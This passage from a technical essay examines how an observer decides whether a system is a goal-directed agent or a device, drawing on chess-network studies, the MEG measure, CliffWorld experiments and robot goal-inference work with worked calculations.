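Adding two symbols of memory halves the excess loss but multiplies the number of contexts that occur by about 2.6. The full table, which also has rows for sequences that never occur, quadruples in size. Each context that occurs takes data to learn, so going from ten symbols of memory to twenty would help only after tens of millions of symbols of data. In Shalizi's proof, the memory the data can support grows by slightly less than one and a half symbols each time the amount of data doubles.

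Shalizi's hypotheses include chains of every length. Chains of any fixed length stay some positive distance from the truth, but longer chains can come arbitrarily close to it. Suppose the device side of the agent-device test also includes chains of every length, recent history is enough to approximate the planner's policy, and Shalizi's conditions on the prior hold. Then, if every hypothesis on the goal side stays at least some fixed positive distance from the truth, the test will classify the planner as a device in the long run, even if one of those hypotheses has the planner's goal right.

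The long run may be far too long to matter, though. Almost every game of chess soon reaches a position that nobody has seen before, so a table of positions would repeatedly lack an entry for the current one. To imitate a chess planner, a device has to generalise from past positions to new ones.

### Chess without search

Neural networks can play chess surprisingly well without explicit search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took positions from 10 million online games and used Stockfish, a top chess engine that searches through possible continuations, to score every legal move in each. They then trained networks to predict those scores. To play, a network scores each legal move once and picks the one with the highest score. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online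 games against people.

On test positions, the network picked Stockfish's move 69.4 per cent of the time, compared with 68.5 per cent for a network half the size and 64.2 per cent for one with 9 million parameters. Memorisation can't explain this, because only 14.7 per cent of the test positions appeared in the training data. Some of the mismatches are harmless, because when several moves tie for best, the choice among them is arbitrary.

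The imitation is still imperfect. In a tournament among programs, the network's rating was 2299 and that of the Stockfish version it learned from was 2711. With that gap, the weaker player can expect about 9 per cent of the points. One weakness shows how a device can copy a planner's moves without carrying out the plan. When several moves all lead to a forced win, the network scores them about equally. Because it has no record of its earlier moves, it may switch between different ways of winning and end up with a draw. Ruoss and colleagues had to add a rule that uses Stockfish in such positions.

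Later networks also play well without search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies a network from the engine Leela Chess Zero and reports that the network, choosing each move in a single pass, won all five games against a player rated above 2100. *Chessformer* (2026) distils Leela into a searchless network with 191 million parameters. Chessformer networks also outperformed fields including Stockfish in elite tournaments, but as part of a full engine.

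"Without search" describes how the program uses the network. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) cites evidence from Jenner and colleagues that chess networks learn some look-ahead internally. This makes no difference to the agent-device test, because a direct mapping from board to move counts as a device hypothesis whatever happens inside it. If the same network were instead the system being observed, the observer might well classify it as an agent, as with AlphaGo's policy network.

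### How shallow does the observer's search have to be?

None of these studies compares the network with a goal hypothesis. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) allows a rough comparison, because it reports how often versions of Stockfish with different search depths choose the same move. The depth-15 version agrees with the depth-11 version on 69 per cent of positions, with depth 9 on 63 per cent, with depth 5 on 47 per cent and with depth 1 on 45 per cent. All of these versions try to win, so an observer who knows the goal but searches only to depth 5 would mispredict more than half of the depth-15 version's moves.

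Suppose that every position has 30 legal moves and that each hypothesis gives its top move the same probability in every position and spreads the rest evenly over the other moves. A match rate of 63 per cent then means a loss of 1.91 nats per move, and 69.4 per cent means 1.65. If these rates held for the same planner and positions, the network would lose 0.26 nats per move less than the depth-9 goal hypothesis, and "device" would be ahead by about 5 nats after 20 moves. The network and a depth-11 hypothesis would be almost level, but a difference that small means nothing because the two studies used different positions and different versions of Stockfish.

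Two further problems make the comparison too generous to the device.

The training data include Stockfish's scores for the moves it rejects, which someone watching games never sees. Ruoss and colleagues also trained small networks to predict only the chosen move. These matched Stockfish 56.7 per cent of the time. Small networks that learned from the scores matched it 63.0 per cent of the time, but they had about 30 times as many examples. At 56.7 per cent, the device hypothesis would beat a goal hypothesis that searches to depth 5 but lose to one that searches to depth 9.

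The network also has to be among the observer's hypotheses. Under a prior that halves the weight for every bit of description, 270 million parameters of 16 bits each put the network about 3 billion nats behind a short search program with the goal "win". At 0.26 nats per move, the network would need over 11 billion moves to catch up. Training a network from nothing on the observed moves would avoid this penalty, but its early predictions would be poor, which would also lower its weight. An observer who starts with a trained network and gives it an ordinary prior weight could therefore say "device" within one game, while an observer who penalizes the network for its description length would say "agent" for as long as anyone could realistically watch.

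### Predicting human players

Human players offer a fairer comparison, because McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested both kinds of model on the same games. Most of the players were probably trying to win. Versions of Stockfish limited to search depths between 1 and 15 predicted 33 to 41 per cent of the players' moves. Every version predicted stronger players more accurately, so cutting the search depth weakens the engine without making it play like a weaker person.

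They then trained nine networks, called Maia, to predict human moves directly. Each network learned from 12 million games at one skill level and chooses moves without searching. On players rated around 1900, the best Maia network predicted 52.9 per cent of moves and depth-15 Stockfish predicted 41.1 per cent. Under the same assumptions as before, this favours the device hypothesis by 0.38 nats per move. At that average rate, 40 moves would give odds of about 4.5 million to 1 for "device", even though the players want to win. A better goal hypothesis, such as one that gives nearly-best moves more probability than blunders, would narrow the gap. Again, the device hypothesis has to start with a trained network.

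Adding a search of ten simulated continuations per move to Maia lowered its accuracy at predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points. This kind of search pulls the prediction towards winning moves, including ones that a person at that level would miss, so the drop doesn't show that people don't look ahead. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which search improved the prediction of human moves once it was properly regularised, that is, kept from straying too far.

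A model that imitates a system can also become less accurate as the system improves. Each Maia network predicts best near the skill level of the players it was trained on. In tests by Tang and colleagues, the network trained on players rated around 1100 predicted 51.5 per cent of moves by players rated up to 1600, but only 45.9 per cent of moves by those above 2000. The network trained on players rated around 1900 predicted 48.5 per cent of the lower group's moves and 53.2 per cent of the higher group's. Maia-2 reduces the problem by taking both players' ratings as inputs. It averages 53.3 per cent across three skill groups, about two points more than any single Maia network.

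The same tests include Leela, which learned to win through self-play, without human games. One of its weaker versions predicted 40.5 per cent of the moves in the lowest group, far behind the 1100-level network. In the highest group it predicted 48.7 per cent and overtook that network. If we treat Leela as a goal hypothesis, greater skill moves the comparison towards "agent" here, because the device model was trained on games by players who were too weak. A capable planner is likely to be classified as a device only if the device models have been trained on enough of its behaviour, or that of something similar, while the goal models still underestimate how well it plans.

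### Is it a mistake if the device predicts best?

One could object that all of these verdicts are correct. Orseau and colleagues classify a system by which description predicts its behavior better, so if a network predicts a chess player better than "wants to win" does, the player should be classified as a device.

The objection is right about predicting more behaviour of the same kind. Shalizi proves that the observer's predictions for the even process converge to the true probabilities even though every hypothesis is false. But however much data it sees, the same observer goes on believing that a single 1 can occur between two 0s. This is impossible in the even process, yet every chain in the hypothesis class gives it a positive probability. Shalizi notes that some non-Bayesian methods do get this right.

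A device verdict means only that the listed goals, combined with the observer's model of planning, made worse predictions than the listed devices. It doesn't establish whether the system has a goal, which is also a question about structure. On the goal-switching run, odds of a trillion to 1 for "device" were no evidence against a sequence of two goals, because no such sequence was on the list.

The difference matters when conditions change. Suppose a triangle's action depends only on its cell, and a device table has recorded 100 visits to every cell. The table now predicts the triangle's actions almost perfectly. Then someone moves the balloon, and the best action changes in half the cells. If the triangle follows the balloon, the table loses 4.64 nats on the triangle's first visit to each changed cell. Its average loss over first visits to all the cells is 2.34 nats, much worse than guessing.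 A goal hypothesis with a match rate of 0.60, which predicted worse than the table before the move, would still lose about 1.11 nats per step if its match rate stayed the same.

Chess networks show a milder version of this. Ruoss and colleagues tried their 9-million-parameter network on Chess960, which has the usual rules but shuffles the starting back rank. The network's online rating fell from 2054 to 1539.

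Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network with about 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's chosen move. It agreed with a newer Stockfish on 56.3 per cent of ordinary test positions, 22.7 per cent of Chess960 starting positions and 2 per cent of artificial positions with up to 15 knights. These figures overstate the decline in skill, since a starting position has many good moves and agreement on the exact one is partly luck. On puzzles with essentially one good move, accuracy fell only from 70.5 per cent for familiar kinds of position to 67.7 per cent for kinds excluded from the training data.

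Results from whole games are mixed. Against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third of six in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960. Its online rating, based mostly on games against people and other bots, was about the same in both. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also rely on memorised openings and patterns, so switching to Chess960 hurts them too, whereas Stockfish searches for the best move the same way in both.

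## When is a capable planner credited with a simple goal?

An observer can classify a system as an agent and still name the wrong goal. A planner pursuing a distant goal passes through nearer states first, and a model that treats one of these states as the goal may predict the planner's moves better than any other model on the observer's list. The observer then concludes that the planner's goal is a state it pursues only as a means.

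A capable planner is credited with a simple goal only if that goal predicts its actions better than both noise and the best device model do. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) provides a way to measure how much better the goal predicts the actions than noise does.

### A goal's lead over noise

*Maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) is the expected log loss of the noise hypothesis minus that of the best-fitting goal hypothesis. For each level of success that a system could have at a goal, MEG uses the most random policy that achieves that level. A less random policy would build in assumptions that the goal doesn't justify. If the system can see the full state of its environment, these policies all have the form

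$$\pi_\beta(y)=\frac{e^{\beta Q_\beta(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{\beta Q_\beta(y')}},$$

where $Q_\beta(y)$ is roughly the utility to expect after action $y$ if the system goes on making mistakes of the same kind. The *rationality parameter* $\beta$ sets how strongly the actions follow the goal. At zero, all actions are equally likely. As $\beta$ grows, the best action becomes nearly certain, and a negative $\beta$ favours the worst one. The score of a policy $\pi$ for a goal $u$ is

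$$\text{MEG}_u(\pi)=\max_\beta\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\big(\ln\pi_\beta(y_t)+\ln|\mathcal{Y}|\big)\Big].$$

At the best $\beta$, the model's expected utility equals the system's. Under this model, mistakes that lose more utility are rarer, whereas the epsilon-greedy rule makes all mistakes equally likely.

In the paper's main example, a mouse sees whether a piece of cheese is to its left or right, and gets a utility of 1 for reaching the cheese and −1 otherwise. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best-fitting $\beta$ is $\ln 2$, and the model correctly gives that choice a probability of 0.8. Its average loss is 0.50 nats, compared with 0.69 for guessing, so the score is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. Doubling all the utilities changes neither score, because the best $\beta$ halves.

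If the observer doesn't know the goal, MEG takes the highest score over a class of utility functions, and the function with that score may not be the system's real goal.

MEG has no device hypotheses, so it covers only half of the agent-device question. A reflex that sends the mouse towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time also beats noise by 0.19 nats, and MEG can't distinguish the reflex from the goal. In the earlier worked example, a goal with a match rate of 0.60 beat noise by 0.274 nats per step, but the verdict was "device" because the device table beat noise by 0.446.

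### When a means predicts as well as the end

Suppose that a system's decisions $D$ affect some final target $T$ only through an intermediate state $S$, so that once we know $S$, the decisions carry no further information about $T$. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the system then looks at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate state as towards the target:

$$\text{MEG}_T(D)\;\le\;\text{MEG}_S(D).$$

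Each side is the best score over all utility functions of the variable in question. The proof turns any utility function over the target into one over the intermediate state, by giving each intermediate state the utility that it leads to on average:

$$u_S(s)=\sum_t P(t\mid s)\,u_T(t).$$

Every policy has the same expected utility under $u_S$ as under $u_T$, so both goals produce the same predictions. MacDermott and colleagues call $S$ a *pseudo-terminal goal*, because the system behaves just as it would if it wanted $S$ for its own sake.

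In an invented example, a robot wants a parcel to arrive next week, but today it can only affect whether the parcel reaches a depot. The parcel will arrive with probability 0.9 if it reaches the depot and 0.2 if it doesn't, so these are the derived utilities of reaching and not reaching the depot. Since MEG doesn't depend on the scale of the utilities, this is the same goal as "get the parcel to the depot". An observer who doesn't know about next week's delivery therefore predicts today's moves exactly as well as one who knows the whole plan.

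This favours near-term goals when the planner looks further ahead than the observer. The observer only has to look as far as the depot to treat it as the goal, whereas using the real goal would mean working out everything that happens between today and next week.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, reach a similar result in a different way. They model a person who chooses between pairs of possible next states, both reached from the same state, and considers the rewards that each will lead to later. An observer fits a reward function to these choices by minimising log loss, but wrongly assumes that the person cares only about the reward in the states shown. With unlimited data, and comparisons that link all the states, the fitted reward of each state equals its long-term value to the person, up to a constant. If someone chooses vegetables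 over ice cream for their health, the observer concludes that they enjoy vegetables.

The observer's model of how choices are made is wrong here, but it predicts these choices perfectly, so the log loss does not reveal the error. The error matters when someone uses the inferred goal for another purpose. In a three-state example, Marklund and colleagues show that a policy maximising the fitted reward stays at the intermediate state forever and gets the worst possible result by the person's real standards.

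A shortage of data can also favour a short-sighted model. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023) studied programs that infer a reward function from an expert's actions. When the programs had few examples, assuming a shorter planning horizon than the expert's often gave policies closer to the expert's. A longer horizon makes more policies optimal for some reward function, which makes it easier to fit the examples by chance. The advantage of a shorter horizon shrinks as data accumulate. Xu and colleagues judged the policies by the true reward they would receive, so the result applies to log loss only by analogy.

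Changing the environment can separate a means from an end. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* includes a test in which a language model had to cross a maze to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key in all 100 runs. An observer who saw only these runs could reasonably list "get the key" as a goal. In a second maze, which had no door and so no use for the key, the model collected it in 17 per cent of runs. The key was therefore mainly a means, but perhaps not entirely, since 75 per cent of the model's non-optimal moves in this maze went towards it. In a third maze, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs.

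### When the planner wants different things at different times

The theorem allows any utility function over the intermediate state, and the one required may be far from simple. In chess, the position ten moves from now screens off the present moves from the final result. The matching utility function gives each position its probability of leading to a win, and computing those probabilities is as hard as the original problem. The depth-limited versions of Stockfish described earlier approximate this function by searching a few moves ahead and scoring the positions they reach. A cruder goal such as "have more pieces than the opponent" fails whenever the planner sacrifices a piece for a later advantage.

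The intermediate state also has to include everything that affects the outcome. Suppose a system keeps a water tank at the right level by opening a valve when the tank is low and closing it when the tank is full, and each happens half the time. The goals "open the valve" and "close the valve" both score zero, because each matches only half the decisions. The valve's position doesn't screen off the decisions from the outcome, since the water level matters too. The goal "open when low and closed when full" includes both and gets the maximum score of 0.69 nats per decision. MacDermott and colleagues point out more generally that an agent may want an intermediate variable to take different values in different circumstances, and so may not look goal-directed towards it.

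An observer with a short list of simple goals is therefore most likely to choose one of them if the planner keeps needing the same thing. In the earlier worked example, a goal needed a match rate above 0.70 to beat the device table. Suppose a planner spends two-thirds of its steps heading for the red balloon, for reasons of its own, and makes the move the observer predicts on 95 per cent of those steps. On the remaining steps it matches only by chance, 25 per cent of the time. The overall match rate is 0.72, so the "red balloon" goal narrowly beats the device table. If the planner spends only half its steps heading for the balloon, the match rate falls to 0.60 and the device table wins, unless the observer allows for changes of goal.

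### A narrower goal than the real one

An observer may credit a planner with a different goal even when the planner's whole goal is on the observer's list. MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The system starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. On each move, wind has a 30 per cent chance of pushing the system one square further up than it intended. The system gains 10 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for entering a cliff square, and loses 1 for entering any other square.

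They enlarged the goal region from one square to four and computed an optimal policy for each size. They then scored each policy for its real goal and for the best goal a small neural network could find among utility functions over the squares. The scores are in nats, and those for the goal the network found are averages over several runs.

| Goal squares | Real goal | Fitted goal |
|---|---|---|
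| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

With four goal squares, the fitted goal scores 16.5 nats higher than the real one. With equal priors, that gives odds of about 15 million to 1 in favour of the wrong goal. The optimal policy always heads for the nearest part of the goal region, so it does just as well at the narrower goal of reaching only the squares in that part. Fewer policies do well at the narrower goal, so success at it is stronger evidence of deliberate pursuit.

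A capable planner can be credited with a simpler goal only if its real goal leaves some choices open, or nearly open. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if exactly one policy is optimal for a goal, that policy gets the maximum possible score for it, so no other goal could do better. When several actions are equally good, the real goal has to divide its probability among them, while a narrower goal can assign more probability to the action the planner happens to take. If the robot in the earlier example could use either of two equally good depots and always chose the northern one, the goal "reach the northern depot" would score $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, more per delivery than "get the parcel delivered".

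The first row shows that the search for a goal is imperfect. If the network can represent the real goal, the fitted goal should score at least as high, but it scored 3.5 nats lower on average. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their method gives only a lower bound. The scores also don't include a penalty for picking a goal after seeing the behaviour, as they would with a prior over many goals. That penalty would be small for an observer who had already listed "reach the nearest goal square".

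Rajcic and Søgaard raise the same difficulty as a general objection. They argue that it is hard to say whether a tennis player wants to win a match or to win it by a certain margin. In CliffWorld, the more specific goal predicts the behaviour better whenever the behaviour is more specific than the real goal requires. Blocking the nearest squares would show whether the planner wanted those squares in particular.

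A second CliffWorld experiment shows how much the scores depend on the model of mistakes. MacDermott and colleagues made the policy choose some actions at random and again scored it for the real goal and a fitted one.

| Error rate | Real goal | Fitted goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |

At an error rate of 0.1, the policy still takes the best action about nine times in ten, but the score for the real goal is only 2.4 nats, compared with 37.8 for the optimal policy with one goal square. The cliff probably explains the low score, because MEG's model gives serious mistakes a very low probability, while this policy is as likely to step off the cliff as to take a harmless detour. The model can fit this behavior only with a low $\beta$, which makes its predictions weak.

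A rough calculation supports this explanation. If there are four actions and 37.8 nats is close to the maximum, then by the match-rate formula an epsilon-greedy model of the real goal would score about 26 nats at an error rate of 0.1 and 18 at 0.2. The fitted goal's scores are close to these. The network's fitted utilities presumably make all mistakes about equally bad, which compensates for the wrong model of mistakes. At an error rate of 0.1, the fitted goal's lead of 23.7 nats corresponds to odds of about 20 billion to 1 in its favor, even though the system's real goal was available and the system nearly always acted on it.

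The observer could also misjudge the goal of a capable planner. The planner's departures from the observer's predictions are not random slips, and neither an epsilon-greedy rule nor a rationality parameter describes them well. If the list of goals is flexible enough, the observer may fit the departures by changing the goal it attributes to the planner when it should have changed its model of how the system plans.

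### Goals that the system avoids

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 nats for the goal of getting the cheese, the same as a mouse that always runs to it. The best-fitting $\beta$ is negative for the mouse that runs away, but MEG doesn't depend on the sign. MacDermott and colleagues note that this is suitable for measuring how unlikely it is that the system's performance is an accident. They also describe a signed version, which is negative when the system does worse than a random policy.

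*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a signed measure that compares a system's performance on a task with what the system could achieve by fully using its capabilities. Random performance scores 0, full use of the capabilities scores 1, and anything worse than random is negative. A score above 1 would mean that the evaluators had misjudged the capabilities, which is a real possibility with a capable planner.

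The artefact is weaker under the epsilon-greedy rule, which doesn't single out the worst action. With four actions, perfect avoidance beats noise by only 0.29 nats per step, compared with 1.39 for perfect pursuit.

A capable planner could easily produce this pattern without caring about the avoided thing. If it walks down a long corridor towards something that isn't on the observer's list, and the red balloon hangs at the end behind it, every step takes it away from the balloon. An unsigned score wrongly makes the planner look strongly directed at the balloon, and a signed score wrongly suggests that it wants to get away.

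More data of the same kind won't determine the sign. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who has to infer both a system's goal and the planning procedure that turns the goal into actions. For any goal and procedure, there is another pair with the opposite goal and a procedure that pursues the opposite of whatever goal it is given. The two pairs produce identical behaviour, and reversing both parts takes only a few extra lines of program, so preferring simple explanations barely helps. The observer has to assume that the system isn't systematically working against itself. In the agent-device test, the observer can do this by allowing only positive values of $\beta$, or only error rates below 3/4 when there are four actions.

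### Goals that almost any behaviour satisfies

If a goal gives every outcome the same utility, every policy is optimal for it. This gives the goal no advantage, because under the rule that Orseau and colleagues use, it predicts behavior no better than noise, as in the earlier case of the maze with no cheese. MEG likewise gives a score of zero to any goal the system cannot affect.

Nearly trivial goals are a more serious problem. Suppose that on every step one of the four actions is dangerous, and the planner never takes it. The goal "stay out of danger" treats the other three as equally good and has a long-run loss of $\ln 3$, or 1.10 nats per step. By the match-rate formula, a goal with one best action per step needs a match rate of about 0.61 to match that loss. If the observer has the planner's real goal on its list but predicts the right move only 55 per cent of the time, "stay out of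 danger" will have the lower loss. This mistake seems natural with a capable planner, since avoiding disasters is useful for most goals and an observer can often recognise a disaster without understanding the plan.

The strength of the effect depends on how much the near-trivial goal rules out. In chess, suppose 10 of 30 legal moves are blunders and the planner never plays one. "Don't blunder" then has a log loss of 3.00 nats per move, compared with 3.40 for guessing. A goal hypothesis that names one best move does equally well if the planner plays that move about 29 per cent of the time. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that Stockfish searching to depth 1 picks the same move as the depth-15 version 45 per cent of the time. The goal of winning, with a very shallow search, should therefore predict a strong engine better than "don't blunder" does.

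Trivial goals become a problem again if the observer tries to learn the planning procedure along with the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a constant goal fits any policy if the planning procedure ignores the goal and outputs that policy. They argue that such pairs are among the simplest that fit the behaviour. Such a pair is really a device hypothesis, because the goal doesn't affect the behaviour. An observer who wants a better model of a capable planner therefore has to restrict the planning procedures it considers, for example to searches of different depths. This leaves any planner outside the restricted set unmodelled.

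### Averaging over goals

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) avoid choosing a single goal by measuring how many times more likely a policy is to arise from optimising a randomly drawn reward function than from picking an action at random for each state. In a variant, they draw *sparse* reward functions, which reward only some states or transitions, as a stand-in for simple goals. They cannot sum the probabilities over all reward functions, so they train a classifier on equal numbers of both kinds of policy. If the classifier gives probability $P$ that a policy came from optimising a reward function, the ratio of the two likelihoods is $P/(1-P)$.

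In small random environments with ten states, the most informative feature was whether a policy stayed put. Policies optimised for some reward stayed put less often and kept more states within reach. Xu and Rivera acknowledge, in comparing their method with that of Orseau and colleagues, that random policies are a crude substitute for a device class. They also argue loosely that short-sighted policies should score low, because many policies share the same greedy first move. The evidence from a larger task, driving a simulated taxi, is inconclusive. When they altered 70 to 80 actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops, the classifiers rated the policy about as goal-directed as before. Even if the ratio worked well, a high value for a capable planner would show only that its policy resembles those that optimise some reward, not whether its goal is near or distant.

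## When does a capable planner look like noise?

A planner looks like noise when neither the best goal hypothesis nor the best device table predicts its actions better than guessing. The agent-device test has no label for this case, so the observer still classifies the system as an agent or a device. Orseau and colleagues include one such case, a triangle that made one of four moves at random at each of 100 steps. The observer assigned a probability of 0.92 to the triangle being a device.

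### A label for random moves

The device side lost 141.64 nats on this run and the goal side 144.11. The paper prints how often the triangle took each action in each context, so the first figure is easy to check. The triangle met eight contexts. In one of them (empty cell ahead, last move right) it went up 3 times, down 8 times, left 4 times and right twice, which costs the table

$$\ln\frac{20!}{3!\cdot 3!\,8!\,4!\,2!}=24.28\text{ nats}.$$

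The eight contexts together give 141.64 nats, exactly the published loss.

The printed counts add up to 99 steps. A fair four-sided die would have a log loss of $99\ln4$, or 137.24 nats, on those steps, and 138.63 on 100 steps. Both sides therefore predicted the triangle worse than the die would have, and the 0.92 reflects only that one side did less badly than the other. With the die as a third hypothesis and equal priors, the die's posterior would have been between 95 and 99 per cent.

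Even the device side's small lead is doubtful. If the goal loss covers all 100 steps and the device loss only 99, the extra step accounts for about 1.4 of the 2.5 nats between them, and the probability of "device" over the same number of steps would be nearer 0.75. Chance also favoured the device side. With this many visits to each context, the table's loss on random moves is on average 7.7 nats higher than the die's, but here it was only 4.4 higher because some contexts happened to look patterned. For example, on all four occasions when the triangle faced a wall after moving up, it went right. With the average difference, the device side's loss would have been about 145 nats, and the observer would have leaned slightly towards "agent".

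### Why long random runs tend towards "device"

In longer runs the observer would more reliably classify the system as a device, partly because of how Orseau and colleagues write the epsilon-greedy rule. The following calculation is original to this reference.

If exactly one of the four actions is best, a goal hypothesis with an error rate of 3/4 gives every action a probability of 1/4, as noise does. If two are best, the error rate must be 1/2, so no single error rate can match noise in both kinds of state. States with two best actions are common in open space. For example, a balloon above and to the right is equally close after a move up or a move right.

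Suppose that half the states have one best action and half have two. A random mover then takes a best action on 3/8 of steps, so the best-fitting error rate is 5/8, or 0.625. With that rate, the hypothesis gives the best action in a one-best state a probability of 0.375 and each of the others 0.208. In a two-best state it gives each best action 0.188 and each of the others 0.313. Every one of these should be 0.25. The average loss per step is

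$$H(0.625)+\tfrac38\ln3+\tfrac12\ln2=1.420\text{ nats},$$

which is 0.034 more than the 1.386 of pure noise. The paper reports a best error rate of "around 0.6" for its random run, which fits a maze with many two-best states and doesn't fit one where a single action is always best.

The device table can reproduce noise exactly, but it has to learn that its rows are uniform. With eight contexts, the table's total loss from learning this exceeds the goal side's total loss, which grows by 0.034 nats per step, for at least the first 500 steps or so. By 1,000 steps the table is usually ahead. After 10,000 steps the goal side has lost about 340 nats more than the die, and the table only about 58 more. This lead of about 280 nats makes the observer certain that a random walker is a device, although the table has learned only that every action is equally likely.

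The more common epsilon-greedy rule takes a best action with probability $1-\epsilon$ and otherwise picks from all the actions, including the best ones. With $\epsilon=1$ it is uniform in every state. Orseau and colleagues mention this version in a footnote and explain that they departed from it so they could integrate over epsilon. If they had kept it, the goal side would score only about 4 nats below the die over 1,000 random steps, compared with about 30 for the table, and the observer would be just as certain, but of "agent" rather than "device". The label for a random walker therefore depends on a choice made for technical convenience. This is an extreme case of the overconfidence that Yang and Zhu describe in choosing between equally good models.

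### When a person's aim is missing from the list

Random moves are an easy case because there is nothing to predict. Two robotics experiments tested whether a capable planner's purposeful behaviour can look just as random, using people whose aims were not among those the robot considered.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, studied a robot arm that carries a cup from a shelf to a table. A person shows the arm how to move, and the robot infers what the person cares about. Its list has 19 goals, each a different weighting of three concerns: moving efficiently, keeping the cup close to the table and keeping it away from a laptop. The robot gives a whole trajectory $x$ with cost $C_\theta(x)$ under goal $\theta$ the probability

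$$P(x\mid\theta,\beta)=\frac{e^{-\beta C_\theta(x)}}{\sum_{x'}e^{-\beta C_\theta(x')}},$$

where the sum runs over 1,500 sample trajectories. The rationality parameter $\beta$ is usually fixed in advance. Here the robot infers it together with the goal, from nine values between 0.01 and 100.

In a simulated test, the demonstration was optimal for keeping the cup close to the table, and the posterior settled on the right goal and the highest $\beta$. A second demonstration was just as optimal, but for keeping the cup away from the person's body, which isn't among the three concerns. This time the posterior spread almost evenly over all 19 goals, at the lowest values of $\beta$. When $\beta$ is close to zero, every goal predicts nearly the same behavior, so the optimal demonstration provided about as little evidence for one goal over another as random movement would.

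Real demonstrations gave similar but messier results. Bobu and colleagues recruited 12 people and compared four situations:

- When people tried to keep the arm away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led to the right goal with a high $\beta$. Combining all 12 lowered the most probable $\beta$ to about 1, from 100 for the best single demonstration, because two people had come too close to the laptop.
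- When people tried to keep the arm away from their own bodies, the posterior stayed on low values of $\beta$, and combining the demonstrations pushed it lower still.
- From another starting position, some of the routes that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. For one of these, the robot concluded with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop.
- When people tried to keep the cup close to the table, which was on the list, a single demonstration gave no clear answer. The optimal trajectory drops straight to the table and stays there, but most people lowered the arm gradually. With all 12 demonstrations the robot found the right goal.

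The last result is closest to the problem of a capable planner. The goal was on the list and people pursued it sensibly, but not in the way the robot's model predicted, so a single demonstration looked noisy. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing goal from a wrong model of how people choose. A low $\beta$ for a capable planner would be ambiguous in the same way. The planner might be pursuing a goal that isn't on the list, or pursuing a listed goal in ways the observer can't follow.

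They also tested shorter inputs, in which a person pushes the arm once while it moves. An earlier paper on this part of the work, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, says that pushes about an unlisted concern produce a small $\beta$ and "seemingly random behavior". The robot estimates $\beta$ from wasted effort,

$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)},$$

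where $u$ is the push, $u^*$ is the gentlest push that would have changed the listed features by the same amount, $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push and $\lambda$ is the weight on effort. Someone who pushes sideways to protect something the robot doesn't know about may also bring the cup slightly closer to the table, but that would be a very inefficient way to do it. In a test with 12 more people, $\hat\beta$ was significantly higher when the robot knew about the feature that the person was correcting (p = 0.0017).

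A final study with 12 participants tested whether this estimate is useful. Each person corrected the arm on four tasks, using both a method that always trusted the corrections and one that learned less from corrections with a low $\hat\beta$. The robot's list included the relevant feature for only two of the tasks. The second method ended significantly closer to the desired behaviour when the feature was missing (p = 0.001), and the methods did about equally well when it was present. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the second method, though they didn't rate it better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted.

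### Walking to an unlisted place

The people in the second experiment pursue their own ends and aren't trying to teach the robot anything, so the robot's position is closer to that of someone watching a planner. In Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, a small quadcopter has to cross a room without hitting a person walking there. It predicts the person's path by assuming that they are heading for a known destination, and it gives higher probability to steps that lengthen the journey less.

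These predictions depend strongly on the value of $\beta$. If a step covers one metre, a step directly away from the destination makes the journey two metres longer than a step towards it. Under the model, the step towards the destination is 1.1 times as probable as the step away when $\beta=0.05$, and nearly 500 million times as probable when $\beta=10$.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three settings, then replayed them to a simulated quadcopter that either used one of these two fixed values or inferred $\beta$ during the walk. When people walked straight to a destination the robot knew, all three versions performed similarly. When people stepped around a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about, the version that inferred $\beta$ generally kept a greater distance and arrived sooner. In the third setting, people walked to two destinations the robot knew and then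 back to the start, which the robot didn't know was a possible destination. On the last leg the walker "appears irrational to the robot", although walking back to the start is no less purposeful than the first two legs. All three versions kept similar distances from the walker, but the one that inferred $\beta$ was several seconds faster.

Fisac and colleagues therefore treat $\beta$ as a measure of confidence in the model, not of how rational the person is. Their robot also gives less weight to older observations, so its confidence can fall on the last leg even after two legs that fitted the model well.

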